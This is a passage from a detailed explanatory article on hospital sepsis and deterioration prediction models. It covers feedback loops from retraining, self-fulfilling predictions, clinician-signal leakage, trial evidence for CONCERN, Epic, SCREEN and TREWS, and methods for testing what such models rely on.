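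When clinicians prevented just 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, one round of retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. *Specificity*, the share of patients without the outcome whom a model correctly leaves unflagged, fell from 0.44 to 0.27. For every 100 patients who would survive, false alarms rose from 56 to 73. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk. The results were later published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, and HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) reports that specificity in the published version fell by 9 to 39 percent after retraining.

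Averaged over all the rounds, specificity fell surprisingly far, from 0.60 to 0.48, when clinicians prevented 5% of the predicted deaths. It fell only a little further, to 0.41, when they prevented 50%. Part of the reason may be that Vaid and colleagues also simulated neglect, by assuming that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe would die because staff paid them less attention. If one patient in ten dies, this adds roughly 40 deaths per 10,000 patients, about as many as clinicians prevent at the 5% rate. The added deaths are especially hard for a model to predict because they occur in patients who looked healthy.

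One model can also damage the training data for another. Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a model that predicts acute kidney injury at the New York hospitals, then trained a second model on the resulting records to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths, 404 occurred within 72 hours after a kidney injury. When the simulated clinicians prevented half of the correctly predicted injuries, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the data. The second model's AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. Developers of the second model might not know that the first had been in use.

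The preprint also simulates using a kidney injury model and a death model at the same time. If a doctor acts on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changes and the other model's earlier prediction may no longer apply. When clinicians acted on 75% of correct predictions, a quarter of the 23,053 kidney predictions became invalid, and the share that were both valid and correct fell from 0.45 to 0.33. These results mostly follow from the assumptions, because the simulation discards a prediction after any action prompted by the other model. In practice, a patient's risk of kidney injury may be much the same after a doctor acts on a prediction of death. The preprint proposes issuing new predictions after each change in treatment, which is sensible either way.

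*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated the opposite error, in which a wrong prediction comes true. A model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the doctor believes it and gives palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies, so the prediction looks correct in the record. The simulation used 31,269 intensive care stays from Boston, with a death rate of about 10%, and started with a model that wrongly predicted death for 20% of the patients who would survive.

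When clinicians trusted a logistic regression model completely, its false alarm rate on unaltered test data kept rising as the researchers updated it. Its AUROC stayed stable because the ranking of patients hardly changed. The researchers reset the threshold after each update to keep the false alarm rate at 20%, but they had to use some altered records to do so. Many of the false alarms in those records now counted as correct predictions of death, so the new threshold allowed more false alarms than intended.

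The choice of training data also mattered. Without feedback, random forest models (which combine many decision trees) did much better when the researchers updated them each year. With feedback, a model trained on the earliest records and never updated did better than the updated one. An earlier study had recommended refitting a logistic regression on only the past year's data to keep up with changes in a hospital, but with feedback this was among the worst methods. Refitting on all the data since the start slowed the damage.

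Adam and colleagues reasonably call this a worst-case analysis. Among 10,000 patients, 1,000 would die anyway. The model would wrongly flag 1,800 of the other 9,000, and if clinicians trusted it completely, all 1,800 would die as well. The death rate would nearly triple, which a hospital would notice. The false alarm rate rose more slowly when simulated clinicians followed the model only some of the time.

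The two teams disagree somewhat about how well hospitals can repair the data. Adam and colleagues found that leaving out every new patient whom the model had flagged worked almost as well as removing only the false labels. Vaid and colleagues tried leaving out patients for whom clinicians had acted on a prediction, and also tried marking those patients in an extra column, but neither fully restored performance. One likely reason for the difference is that false labels in the first simulation occurred only among flagged patients, whereas neglect in the second also affected patients without alerts. Vaid and colleagues also say that many hospitals don't currently record whether clinicians acted on each alert, which both remedies in their preprint require.

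Simulations like these can show that retraining is risky if clinicians respond in a certain way, but not how often clinicians do respond that way. Vaid and colleagues cite a real case, in which a hospital retired its sepsis model during the COVID-19 pandemic, but it isn't an example of feedback, because the pandemic had changed the patients.

### Harm that improves the score

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can harm patients without losing accuracy, in which case monitoring its accuracy would not raise an alarm. In their hypothetical example, a cancer center gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer but wants to treat fewer people because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best outlook, those with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better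 to radiotherapy, so the center stops treating the patients who benefit most.

The numbers in this example are invented because the paper's main text gives none. Of 100 patients with slow-growing tumors, 60 survive for six months with radiotherapy. Of 100 with fast-growing tumors, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. Under the old policy, the model's AUROC is 0.60. Under the new one, 20 more patients die, and the AUROC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

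The proof covers a simple setting. The model has one yes/no input, and there is one treatment and one outcome. Before the model, clinicians treated either everybody or nobody. Afterwards they treat only one of the two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. Since only one group's treatment changes, the change in AUROC shows whether that group did better or worse:

| Whom clinicians treat after deployment | Whom they treated before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
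|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the top row, and the hospital that saved 30 lives belongs in the bottom one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated many combinations of risks and treatment effects, and found that harmful policies could raise the AUROC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. The simulations used no patient data. Real wards seldom meet the table's conditions, because clinicians usually treat some patients and not others before they have a model. The table is therefore at best a rough guide for a sepsis alert.

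Checking calibration would have revealed the problem in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 20% of them survived. But good calibration doesn't show that a model is useful. In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment neither harms nor helps patients, because it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

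Doctors can create the same problem without a computer. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses patients in a coma. If doctors withdraw life support because they predict a poor outcome, the patient dies and the prediction appears correct. Some of these patients would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts those cases as self-fulfilling too, because the prediction still affected how the patient died. The record doesn't show which patients would have lived, so doctors can't learn from their mistakes.

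A fixed rule can also hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that denies patients ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, if a model gives them less than a 10% chance of survival. Suppose stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure fall below that threshold. If ECMO improves enough to save them, the hospital won't find out, because none of them will receive it.

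### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

Caruana and colleagues would repair the pneumonia model by hand, either by removing the effect of asthma or by making it raise the risk. With the effect removed, the model predicts the same risk for a patient with asthma as for anyone else with the same findings, which is still too low if asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous at home. Other inputs, such as wheezing, might also preserve some of the misleading pattern. An expert who makes asthma raise the risk instead has to decide by how much, and inpatient data can't be used to estimate that.

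A more general remedy is to predict the outcome under a treatment the developer specifies in advance. In the invented pneumonia hospital, such a model would give the doctor two estimates to compare for a patient with asthma, a 5% risk of death with intensive care and a 20% risk at home. Cooper and colleagues planned something similar in 1997, using a separate study that had followed pneumonia patients in hospitals and at home.

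Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this approach but say it requires either large randomized trials with detailed information about each patient, or ordinary records plus the assumption of *no unobserved confounding*. Under that assumption, among patients who look the same in the record, those who got the treatment and those who didn't were otherwise equally likely to do well.

Developers can't verify that assumption from hospital records. Suppose doctors had treated 20 patients with asthma at home because the patients seemed cheerful and had family to look after them, and one of the 20 died. If nobody wrote down those reasons, the data would suggest a 5% risk of death at home, the same as in intensive care. A developer could add more inputs and more patients without finding the mistake. It arises because clinicians act on things they notice but don't record, which is also the source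 of many care-process signals.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test to be a *cluster randomized trial*, in which researchers randomly choose which caregivers can use the model, then compare outcomes between patients whose caregivers have it and patients whose caregivers don't. Cooper and colleagues had proposed a similar trial for the pneumonia models, to check whether clinicians with the model treated more patients at home without more deaths or serious complications. Such a trial works even if the record omits some of the reasons for a doctor's decision, because those reasons don't affect who gets the model.

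## Prospective studies: do alerts come before suspicion, and do they help?

A randomized trial can show whether a model helps patients even if nobody knows what the model relies on. Accuracy on past records can't show this, because an alert helps only if somebody does something different as a result. Suppose a doctor orders an antibiotic at 1:00, but the pharmacy is running late and the patient would otherwise get the first dose at 2:30. At 1:20 a sepsis alert prompts a pharmacist to prepare the drug at once, and the patient gets it perhaps an hour sooner. Truncation at the order would discard this alert because it came after the doctor suspected sepsis. An alert can also come hours before anyone suspects sepsis and achieve nothing, because a nurse dismisses it or because the patient would have done just as well with later treatment.

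Most prospective studies test whether alerts help, but not whether they come before clinicians' suspicion. Few have a strong design. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, covers 22 studies, only one of which was a randomized trial.

### Passing on a nurse's worry

CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs) is an early warning system that deliberately uses care-process signals. Its designers explain why in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*. Nurses write their concerns throughout the electronic record, for example in comments next to a measurement, but colleagues rarely look at these entries. With a paper chart, a worried nurse could circle a value in red or put a colored sheet at the front. CONCERN looks for the electronic equivalents and shows the result to the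 whole team.

The main argument against treating every care-process signal as a flaw is that an alert reflecting a nurse's worry may be news to the doctor, even though it gives the nurse no new information. Nurses also notice things that the vital signs don't yet show, such as paler skin or blood pressure that recovers more slowly after they turn the patient.

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, which combines many decision trees trained on data from 217,166 hospital stays. It uses the previous 24 hours of a patient's record to predict deterioration in the next 24, defined as death, cardiac arrest, sepsis, a call to the emergency team or a transfer to intensive care. Staff decide whether to make those calls and transfers, so clinicians' judgment enters the label as well as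 the inputs. The inputs include when nurses record observations and how they decide to give medications. Every hour the system updates a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name, which all the patient's nurses and doctors can see.

The researchers randomly assigned 74 units in four hospitals in the northeastern United States, 37 to show the icon and 37 to give usual care. Each hospital took part for a year between October 2020 and October 2022, and the analysis covered 60,893 stays:

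| | Icon shown (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death as the first event | 181 | 265 | 0.64 |
| Sepsis as the first event | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 |
| Unexpected transfer to intensive care as the first event | 505 | 377 | 1.25 |
| Average length of stay | 157.9 hours | 172.7 hours | 0.91 |

For the three events, the ratio compares the risk at any given moment of the stay, so 0.64 means a 36% lower risk of death. The preprint reports that stays were 11.2% shorter, but its averages and ratio both give about 8.6%. There was no clear difference in cardiac arrests or readmissions.

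The trial later appeared in *Nature Medicine*. NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rates as 0.55% in the intervention group and 0.95% in the usual-care group, or one death prevented for every 250 patients. This slightly overstates the benefit, because 12 of the 21 intensive care units were in the usual-care group. Applying the adjusted ratio to the usual-care rate gives about one death prevented for every 300 patients, which would still be a large benefit from displaying an icon.

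However, this count leaves out patients who died after sepsis or an unexpected transfer, because the analysis followed each patient only to the first event. If a tenth of the patients with sepsis died, that alone would add about 300 deaths to the 446 in the table. The extra transfers could also have lowered the count, since later deaths among those patients weren't included. By the adjusted ratios, showing the icon led to about 100 more transfers and about 100 fewer counted deaths. The transfers could explain the whole fall in deaths only if nearly all of those extra patients later died, which is very unlikely.

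The researchers also excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care order before any of the events. If a red icon prompted doctors to discuss such orders sooner, more dying patients would have been excluded from the CONCERN group, and its death rate would look lower than it was. Counting every death in both groups, including those of the excluded patients, would deal with both problems.

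CONCERN's alerts can't come before the suspicion of the nurse whose charting it uses. Rossetti and colleagues say it predicts deterioration 42 hours earlier than other early warning systems, but that figure compares it with other software, not with when a clinician first became worried. The rise in transfers to intensive care is consistent with doctors acting on nurses' worries they hadn't known about. But the trial had no group with an icon based on vital signs, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from using the nurses' concern and how much any reasonable warning would have produced.

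### Faster antibiotics from a weak model

In the Michigan data, version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model ranked patients no better than chance before clinicians' first orders. It still seems to have helped patients in a Cleveland emergency department (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System*).

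Tarabichi (2021), in *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*, describes how the hospital prepared. Staff ran the model silently for nine months and found that its alert came before the first antibiotic in 53.6% of cases. So in nearly half, clinicians had already decided to treat before the alert could have helped them to. From August to December 2019, the hospital used the last digit of each patient's internal ID number to decide who would get a visible alert. For those patients, the alert appeared on the department's tracking board and also went to a pharmacist. For the others, the software recorded it without showing anyone:

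| | Alert visible (285 patients) | Alert hidden (313 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotic | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Median time from alert to antibiotic order | 0.6 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Median time from antibiotic order to first dose | 0.4 hours | 0.7 hours |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 |
| Deaths in hospital | 13 (4.6%) | 25 (8.0%) |

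The difference in deaths could easily be due to chance (p = 0.086), but the other differences were statistically significant.

The row for time from order to first dose is the most informative about whether alerts repeat what doctors already suspect. The 18 minutes saved after the order can't come from earlier recognition and probably came from the pharmacist. The shorter time from alert to order is harder to interpret. Some doctors may have learned something from the alert, while others may already have suspected sepsis and acted sooner because a pharmacist was involved.

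Tarabichi also analyzed the 341 patients for whom the score came first, presumably before any antibiotic. The median time to an antibiotic was 2.7 hours with a visible alert and 3.6 hours without. This comparison is fair because nobody could see an alert until it fired, so showing it couldn't affect who was in the subgroup. A larger effect is also to be expected in this subgroup, since an alert can't speed up a dose the patient has already had. But a doctor may suspect sepsis for some time before giving an antibiotic, so the score didn't necessarily come before suspicion in these patients.

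An extra 1.6 days alive and out of hospital is a surprisingly large gain from antibiotics given 42 minutes earlier. Across all the patients, time to an antibiotic correlated only weakly with days alive and out of hospital (−0.18). The alert may have changed other parts of care, or the groups may have differed by chance, as can happen with 598 patients in one hospital.

A much more accurate model doesn't necessarily save more time. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a cluster randomized trial of a model with an AUROC of 0.93 in a Thai hospital. The median time from triage to antibiotic fell from 50 minutes to 46, and the share of patients who received an antibiotic within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%. The Thai staff were already treating patients quickly, so even a perfect model could have saved them less time than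 the Cleveland hospital saved with a poor one.

Some alerts don't change treatment. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* summarizes a randomized study by Scott and colleagues in which two machine learning models triggered an alert for septic shock, a dangerous form of sepsis. In one group, 39.0% of patients received the early treatment the study measured, compared with 38.9% in the other. The alert had no material effect on shock or on the time to an antibiotic.

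### An alert that uses no orders

SCREEN, a trial led by Yaseen Arabi in five Saudi hospitals, tested a much simpler alert, which fires if a patient has at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The alert doesn't use lactate orders or antibiotics, so it can't fire because a clinician has ordered them. But if a worried nurse checks the patient more often, the alert still has more chances to fire.

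The trial used a *stepped-wedge* design, in which every ward starts without the intervention and wards adopt it in a random order. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the software first ran with its alerts hidden on all 45 wards, and the researchers then planned to make the alerts visible on five more wards every two months. Researchers can therefore compare each ward with itself, but the hidden alerts come mostly from earlier in the trial than the visible ones.

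This timing caused a serious problem because the pandemic began partway through the trial, which ran from October 2019 to July 2021. Critical Care Reviews reports that 11.8% of patients on wards with visible alerts had COVID-19 at admission, compared with 5.2% on wards with hidden alerts. Within 90 days, 937 of 29,442 patients (3.2%) had died in the hospital with visible alerts and 961 of 30,613 (3.1%) with hidden ones. But after adjustment for time and the mix of patients, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

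The adjusted result implies that about 3.7% of the patients with visible alerts would have died without them. This figure is an estimate from a statistical model of how deaths would have changed during the pandemic, and a different model might have given a different answer. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) accepted the adjusted result without question, while Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* argued that hospitals shouldn't change their systems because of it.

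The alerts changed what staff did. Among patients who triggered one, 14.4% got intravenous fluids within 12 hours if the alert was visible, compared with 6.8% if it was hidden. Lactate tests were also more common with visible alerts (14.2% vs. 10.3%). So were some harms, including cardiac arrest calls, new dialysis, and infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that often takes hold after antibiotics. But patients needed fewer drugs to raise their blood pressure.

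If the benefit is real, an alert can help patients without using clinicians' orders as inputs. But SCREEN doesn't show that its alerts found patients whom nobody suspected of having an infection. When the alert was hidden from clinicians, 72% of the patients who triggered it still started a new antibiotic during their ward stay, so clinicians must have suspected an infection in most of them without the alert, though perhaps later than they could have.

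### Prompt doctors and earlier years

The Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, has the best-known results of any sepsis model, though not from a randomized trial. In a 2022 study by Roy Adams and colleagues, summarized in Physician's Weekly, the system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis for whom the alert came before the first antibiotic. Patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours had an adjusted risk of dying in the hospital 3.3 percentage points lower than the others, a relative reduction of 18.7%. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a difference of 4.5 points among patients the system also marked as high-risk. It also reports that several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, which sells the system.

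The comparison shows only that patients did better when clinicians responded promptly, because every patient in it had an alert. The reasons for a slow response may also affect survival. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the example of an overworked team that would have given worse care with or without an alert. Adams replied that such conditions had little effect on how clinicians responded, and that earlier evidence supports fast treatment.

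His reply doesn't address the doctor's own suspicion. A doctor who already suspects sepsis can confirm an alert in seconds, while one who doesn't has to examine the patient first. A prompt confirmation is therefore partly a sign that the doctor already suspected sepsis. If patients do better when their doctors suspect sepsis early, those with prompt confirmations would tend to do better even if the alerts had no effect. The bias could also run the other way, because doctors may respond fastest to the sickest patients. The study adjusted for recorded severity but couldn't adjust for unrecorded suspicion.

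A before-and-after study at least includes patients who had no alert. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied COMPOSER, a neural network that alerts nurses in two San Diego emergency departments. It included 6,217 adults with sepsis between January 2021 and April 2023. Ya Libnan reports that the in-hospital death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower after the departments started using COMPOSER, a relative reduction of 17%.

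Those two figures imply that the death rate fell from about 11% to about 9%. A fall of that size could occur without the system saving anyone. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 patients with sepsis and 11 die. Then an alert prompts staff to take more cultures and give more antibiotics, so 20 milder cases also meet the usual definition of sepsis, and all of them survive. The death rate falls to 11 in 120, or 9.2%. The pandemic was also easing during those years, which would have changed both the patients and their care. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these explanations from a real benefit, so COMPOSER may still work.

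Another non-randomized design, which compares patients just above and just below the alert threshold, comes closer to a trial. If an alert fires at a score of 60, patients who score 59 and 61 should be almost the same, except that only the second group gets an alert. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation* describes a study by Gallo and colleagues that used this design to evaluate a deterioration score that prompts a nurse and a doctor to meet. Among patients near the threshold, the alert lowered the share whose care had to be escalated by 10.4 percentage points. Gallo and colleagues saw this fall as a good sign, while the CONCERN researchers saw a rise in transfers to intensive care as one. Both interpretations may be right, but an outcome that staff decide is hard to use as a measure of benefit, because either a rise or a fall can seem like success.

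### What the FDA cleared

In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared TREWS for sale under the name Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device. HealthDay (2026) quotes Suchi Saria, who led its development, saying that no other cleared device "monitors for sepsis prior to clinician suspicion". It also reports that the tool has helped doctors detect sepsis two to 48 hours earlier than traditional methods. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* makes the stronger claim of detection up to 48 hours before a clinician suspects sepsis. Bayesian Health's own announcement (2026) makes the narrower claim that this was the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to get this kind of clearance.

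The FDA's clearance document (2026) supports the narrower claim, stating that the device runs continuously on adult patients in acute care, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. That statement doesn't show whether the device's flags come before a clinician's suspicion.

The company tested the device on 7,732 stays at four hospitals. Software first ruled out patients with no sign of infection or organ failure, and doctors then reviewed the remaining records to decide who had sepsis and when it began. The device flagged 185 of the 233 patients with sepsis (79.4%) and wrongly flagged 784 of the 7,499 without it. Of its 1,895 flags, 221 (11.7%) were correct.

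A flag counted as correct if it came within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis, before or after. For the patient on the ward, a flag at midnight would count, even though the doctor had ordered cultures eleven hours earlier. The document doesn't compare the timing of the flags with that of the first culture, lactate test or antibiotic, so it doesn't show how often the device flagged a patient before clinicians suspected sepsis. The device's 115 inputs include care-process signals, such as medications, procedures and requests for specialist consultations.

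The 79.4% also missed the company's target. The company had decided in advance that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval should exceed 80%, but the lower end was 74.2%. The FDA accepted the device based on its overall performance. CIDRAP explains that this kind of clearance means the agency considers a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It isn't an endorsement of every claim the company makes.

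The 2022 study gives the claim some support, because TREWS often fired before the first antibiotic. But an alert that comes before treatment can still come after clinicians suspect sepsis, as in Cleveland.

The FDA compared TREWS to an existing device, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which is meant only for patients whom clinicians already suspect of having sepsis. In *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues enrolled only hospital patients for whom a clinician had ordered a blood culture. The score's 22 inputs are age, vital signs and blood test results. In 698 patients from hospitals not involved in its development, the score had an AUROC of 0.81 for sepsis within 24 hours.

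Because every patient in that test had a culture order, the 0.81 is good evidence that the ImmunoScore adds information beyond the decision to take a culture. The score places each patient in one of four risk groups. About 22% of the 698 patients had sepsis, and applying the published likelihood ratios to that rate gives a risk of about 70% in the highest group and about 3% in the lowest. None of the patients in the lowest group died in the hospital, compared with 18.2% in the highest.

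These results don't measure how the score performs in patients whom nobody suspects of having sepsis, and the developers don't claim that they do. The study also measured only the score's accuracy, not whether doctors who see it treat patients better. But the ImmunoScore has evidence for the use its label describes, whereas the FDA document for TREWS reports no test of the claim about clinicians' suspicion.

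### When repeating a suspicion can help

An alert that repeats one person's suspicion can help only if it reaches someone else who doesn't know about the suspicion and could act on it. In the CONCERN trial, a nurse was worried and a doctor may not have known. In Cleveland, a doctor had ordered an antibiotic and the pharmacist didn't know it was urgent. Both results fit this argument, and the time saved between order and first dose in Cleveland is hard to explain any other way.

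The argument doesn't work when the person who suspects sepsis also makes the decision. The doctor on the ward learned nothing new from the 1:20 alert. A message to the pharmacy at that moment might have had some value, but the hospital could have sent it automatically whenever a doctor ordered cultures, without a model. The Cleveland trial didn't test whether the model did better than a simple rule like that.

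Repeating a suspicion also doesn't help patients whom nobody is worried about. CONCERN will tend to give these patients a green icon, which could falsely reassure a doctor, just as a low rating from the lactate model could. The trial's overall result includes any harm of this kind, so the harm probably didn't outweigh the benefit, but some patients could still have been worse off. Because charting takes time, a nurse with too many patients may record less about each of them, which could turn icons green on the wards where patients are in most danger. Rossetti and colleagues report lower mortality even though hospitals were short of staff during the trial, which is somewhat reassuring. They acknowledge that nurses in other countries may work differently.

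A hospital that knows what the icon is based on can manage these risks. It can tell doctors to treat a red icon like a message from a worried colleague, and not to assume that a patient with a green one is safe. It would have no reason to give this advice about a model it believed to be independent of its clinicians' judgment, even if the model's score depended on the same signals.

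## Tests that separate patient signals from care-process signals

A hospital can give its doctors that sort of advice only if it knows what its model relies on. Five tests can help it find out, and Yang and colleagues have proposed a sixth that is more thorough but takes much more work. Any of the five may detect a model whose predictions repeat clinicians' suspicions, but such a model can pass any of them under the wrong conditions.

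### A baseline that has only clinicians' actions

In the simplest test, developers train a second model only on staff actions: orders and their times, treatments, and how often staff took measurements. They then score both models on the same patients at the same moments. If the original model doesn't clearly beat this baseline, its score is not evidence that it learned anything from the patients' physiology. The hypothetical lactate model would fail this test because it uses only staff actions.

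A full model can also outperform the baseline because the baseline is weak. The billing models described earlier had the date of each charge but not the hour, so a full model could have outperformed them partly by using the time of a blood test, such as 4 a.m. The baseline needs all the information about clinicians' actions that the full model has, and as much tuning.

A stricter version compares only patients for whom the staff did the same things. In the invented hospital, 170 patients have a lactate order, and 80 of them have sepsis. The lactate model gives all 170 the same risk, so its AUROC within this group is 0.5. Suppose 64 of the 80 patients with sepsis breathe fast, as do 9 of the 90 without it. A model that uses fast breathing has an AUROC of 0.85 within the group, so it adds information beyond the clinicians' suspicion. The Sepsis ImmunoScore was tested this way in patients with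 culture orders.

But clinicians already suspect sepsis in these patients. An early warning is meant for the other 830. Only 20 of them have sepsis, so researchers need a very large database to score a model on that group with any precision.

### Deleting the orders

Developers can instead delete the columns for orders, treatments and test times and retrain the model. But as the hospital-record studies showed, a small drop in the score doesn't show what the original model relies on, and the remaining test results still indicate which tests clinicians ordered.

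Vital signs can also reflect a clinician's worry, because worried staff take them more often. Developers can easily delete a column that counts the readings, but many models also use summaries, such as the highest pulse of the past four hours, that partly depend on how often staff take readings. Suppose that a stable patient's pulse has a 5% chance of being above 110 at any one reading. The chance that the highest pulse in four hours is above 110 is 5% if a nurse takes one reading, but 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%, if a worried nurse takes one every fifteen minutes. This calculation assumes that the readings are independent. Real ones resemble each other, so the effect would be smaller.

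A developer could keep only one reading per patient every four hours, at fixed times, and check whether the score changes. This would remove most of the nurse's influence, but also any signs of real deterioration between the fixed times, so a fall in the score could again result from either loss. Yang and colleagues warn that neither a feature's importance nor a single deletion can establish how much clinicians' judgment contributed. To establish that, researchers need to know why each measurement was taken.

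### Stopping at several recognition proxies

Truncation tests more directly whether a model gives early warning. Yang and colleagues want researchers to repeat it with several plausible proxies for when clinicians recognized the problem, such as a written suspicion, a test order or the first treatment. If the score stays high with every proxy, the model can rank patients before clinicians visibly act, though they may already have suspicions they haven't recorded.

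Researchers also have to decide how to handle patients whose records contain no such action, and the decision can affect the result. In the validation of Epic's version 2 in four health systems, if a septic patient had no antibiotic, lactate or culture order before meeting the sepsis criteria, the researchers left the cut-off at the time the patient met the criteria. This is reasonable, but it makes the two cut-offs identical for those patients, which brings the two AUROCs closer together. The small drop in that study therefore depends partly on how many such patients there were.

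The size of the drop after truncation doesn't measure the clinicians' contribution, because truncation also removes later signs of the illness itself. For example, an invented model uses only whether a patient breathes fast. In the afternoon, after the orders, 80 of 100 septic patients and 90 of 900 others breathe fast, and the model scores 0.85. In the morning, before any order, the illness has barely begun. Only 40 of the septic patients breathe fast, and still 90 of the others, so the score is 0.65. Truncation lowers the score by 0.20, although the model uses nothing that clinicians did.

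The second model uses only how often nurses measure blood pressure. If worried nurses start measuring more often two hours before the doctor orders a lactate test, the model may score as well on predictions made shortly before the order as on later ones. In that case, truncation does not lower its score, even though the model relies entirely on clinicians' actions.

Truncation can also change the mix of patients, as in the earlier example of the 200 with a lactate order. Yang and colleagues therefore say the drop in score can't directly measure how much clinical judgment contributes, and advise comparing similar patients over similar periods where possible. Testing a model that doesn't use orders at the same cut-offs, as the Michigan researchers did, gives a rough idea of how far any model's score would fall.

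### Hospitals with other ordering habits

External validation can test whether a model relies on clinicians' orders only if clinicians at the new hospital order tests differently. Researchers would first have to compare how often clinicians at each hospital order the relevant tests for patients with and without the condition. A hospital that tests everyone by protocol would be especially revealing, since the lactate model's score falls from 0.85 to 0.50 there. A hospital that has just introduced such a protocol would be better still, because researchers could compare the months before and after in similar patients, using the same label.

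Ordering rates alone can mislead, though. In the earlier example from Yang and colleagues, two groups of clinicians order equally often, but one group's decisions are right 90% of the time and the other's 60%. A model that just follows the order is right 75% of the time if each group sees half the patients. At a new hospital, it is right 84% of the time if the better group sees 80% of the patients, and 66% of the time if that group sees 20%. So a model can do better in external validation because the new hospital has better clinicians. Among patients of the weaker group, whose clinicians most need help, the model's average squared error is 0.2625, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving everyone a 50% risk.

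A drop in a model's score at a new hospital is also hard to interpret. When researchers tested a model from Boston in Berlin, the patients, the definition of infection and the habits of the staff were all different.

### Running the model silently

Silent running can expose faults that tests on old records miss. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2023) describe one such case at Duke University's hospitals in *A case study on deep learning label leakage*. They trained a recurrent neural network on 17,491 children's hospital encounters, 464 of them with sepsis, to predict sepsis within the next six hours. Its AUROC was 0.936 on held-out patients and 0.937 on 6,545 encounters from a later period, so it had passed a common form of external validation.

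For two months, the hospital's computers ran the model every fifteen minutes and sent its alarms only to the developers, who expected about two a day and got about thirty. The model raised an alarm for almost every patient in the emergency department within an hour of arrival.

The cause was the length of the records. The developers had cut septic children's training records at the onset of sepsis, which reduced their average length from 459.6 hours to 39.6, while other children's records averaged 77.3 hours. They then padded every record shorter than 168 hours with zeros to that length. A rescaling step inside the network gave records with more padding a lower average, and the model learned to associate short records with sepsis, although on a live ward every newly arrived patient has a short record.

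The test on the later period did not reveal this because the developers gave the model all the data at once, whereas a live model gets new data hour by hour. After they removed the rescaling step and retrained the model, its AUROC was 0.782. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that the leak had inflated the earlier score. It surely had, but the leak may not explain the whole drop, because they kept the other settings unchanged and these may not have suited the altered network.

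This leak came from how the developers prepared the data. Silent running alone would not have exposed a model that relied on culture orders, because live records contain those orders just as old records do. To catch that kind of model, a hospital has to compare the time of each alert during the silent period with the time of the clinicians' first action, as the Cleveland hospital did. Silent running also shows whether the model's inputs arrive in time and how often they are missing.

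### Judging the patient only from what was visible

All five tests usually score the model against a recorded outcome, such as a sepsis label. This is appropriate for testing whether a model predicts that outcome. To test the stronger claim that a model detects a change in the patient before clinicians do, Yang and colleagues want evaluators to establish when the change, which they call a "departure from the clinical course", first became recognizable. A departure is recognizable once the record contains enough evidence to identify it, even if no one has done so.

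The first step is to build this reference. Evaluators write down in advance what counts as a departure, taking account of clinical standards, the patient's own baseline and the stage of care. They can't define it as a change that clinicians haven't noticed, because then a model that detected it would be ahead of them by definition. They also fix a series of times, and reviewers judge the record as it stood at each one. (A validated rule can take the reviewers' place.)

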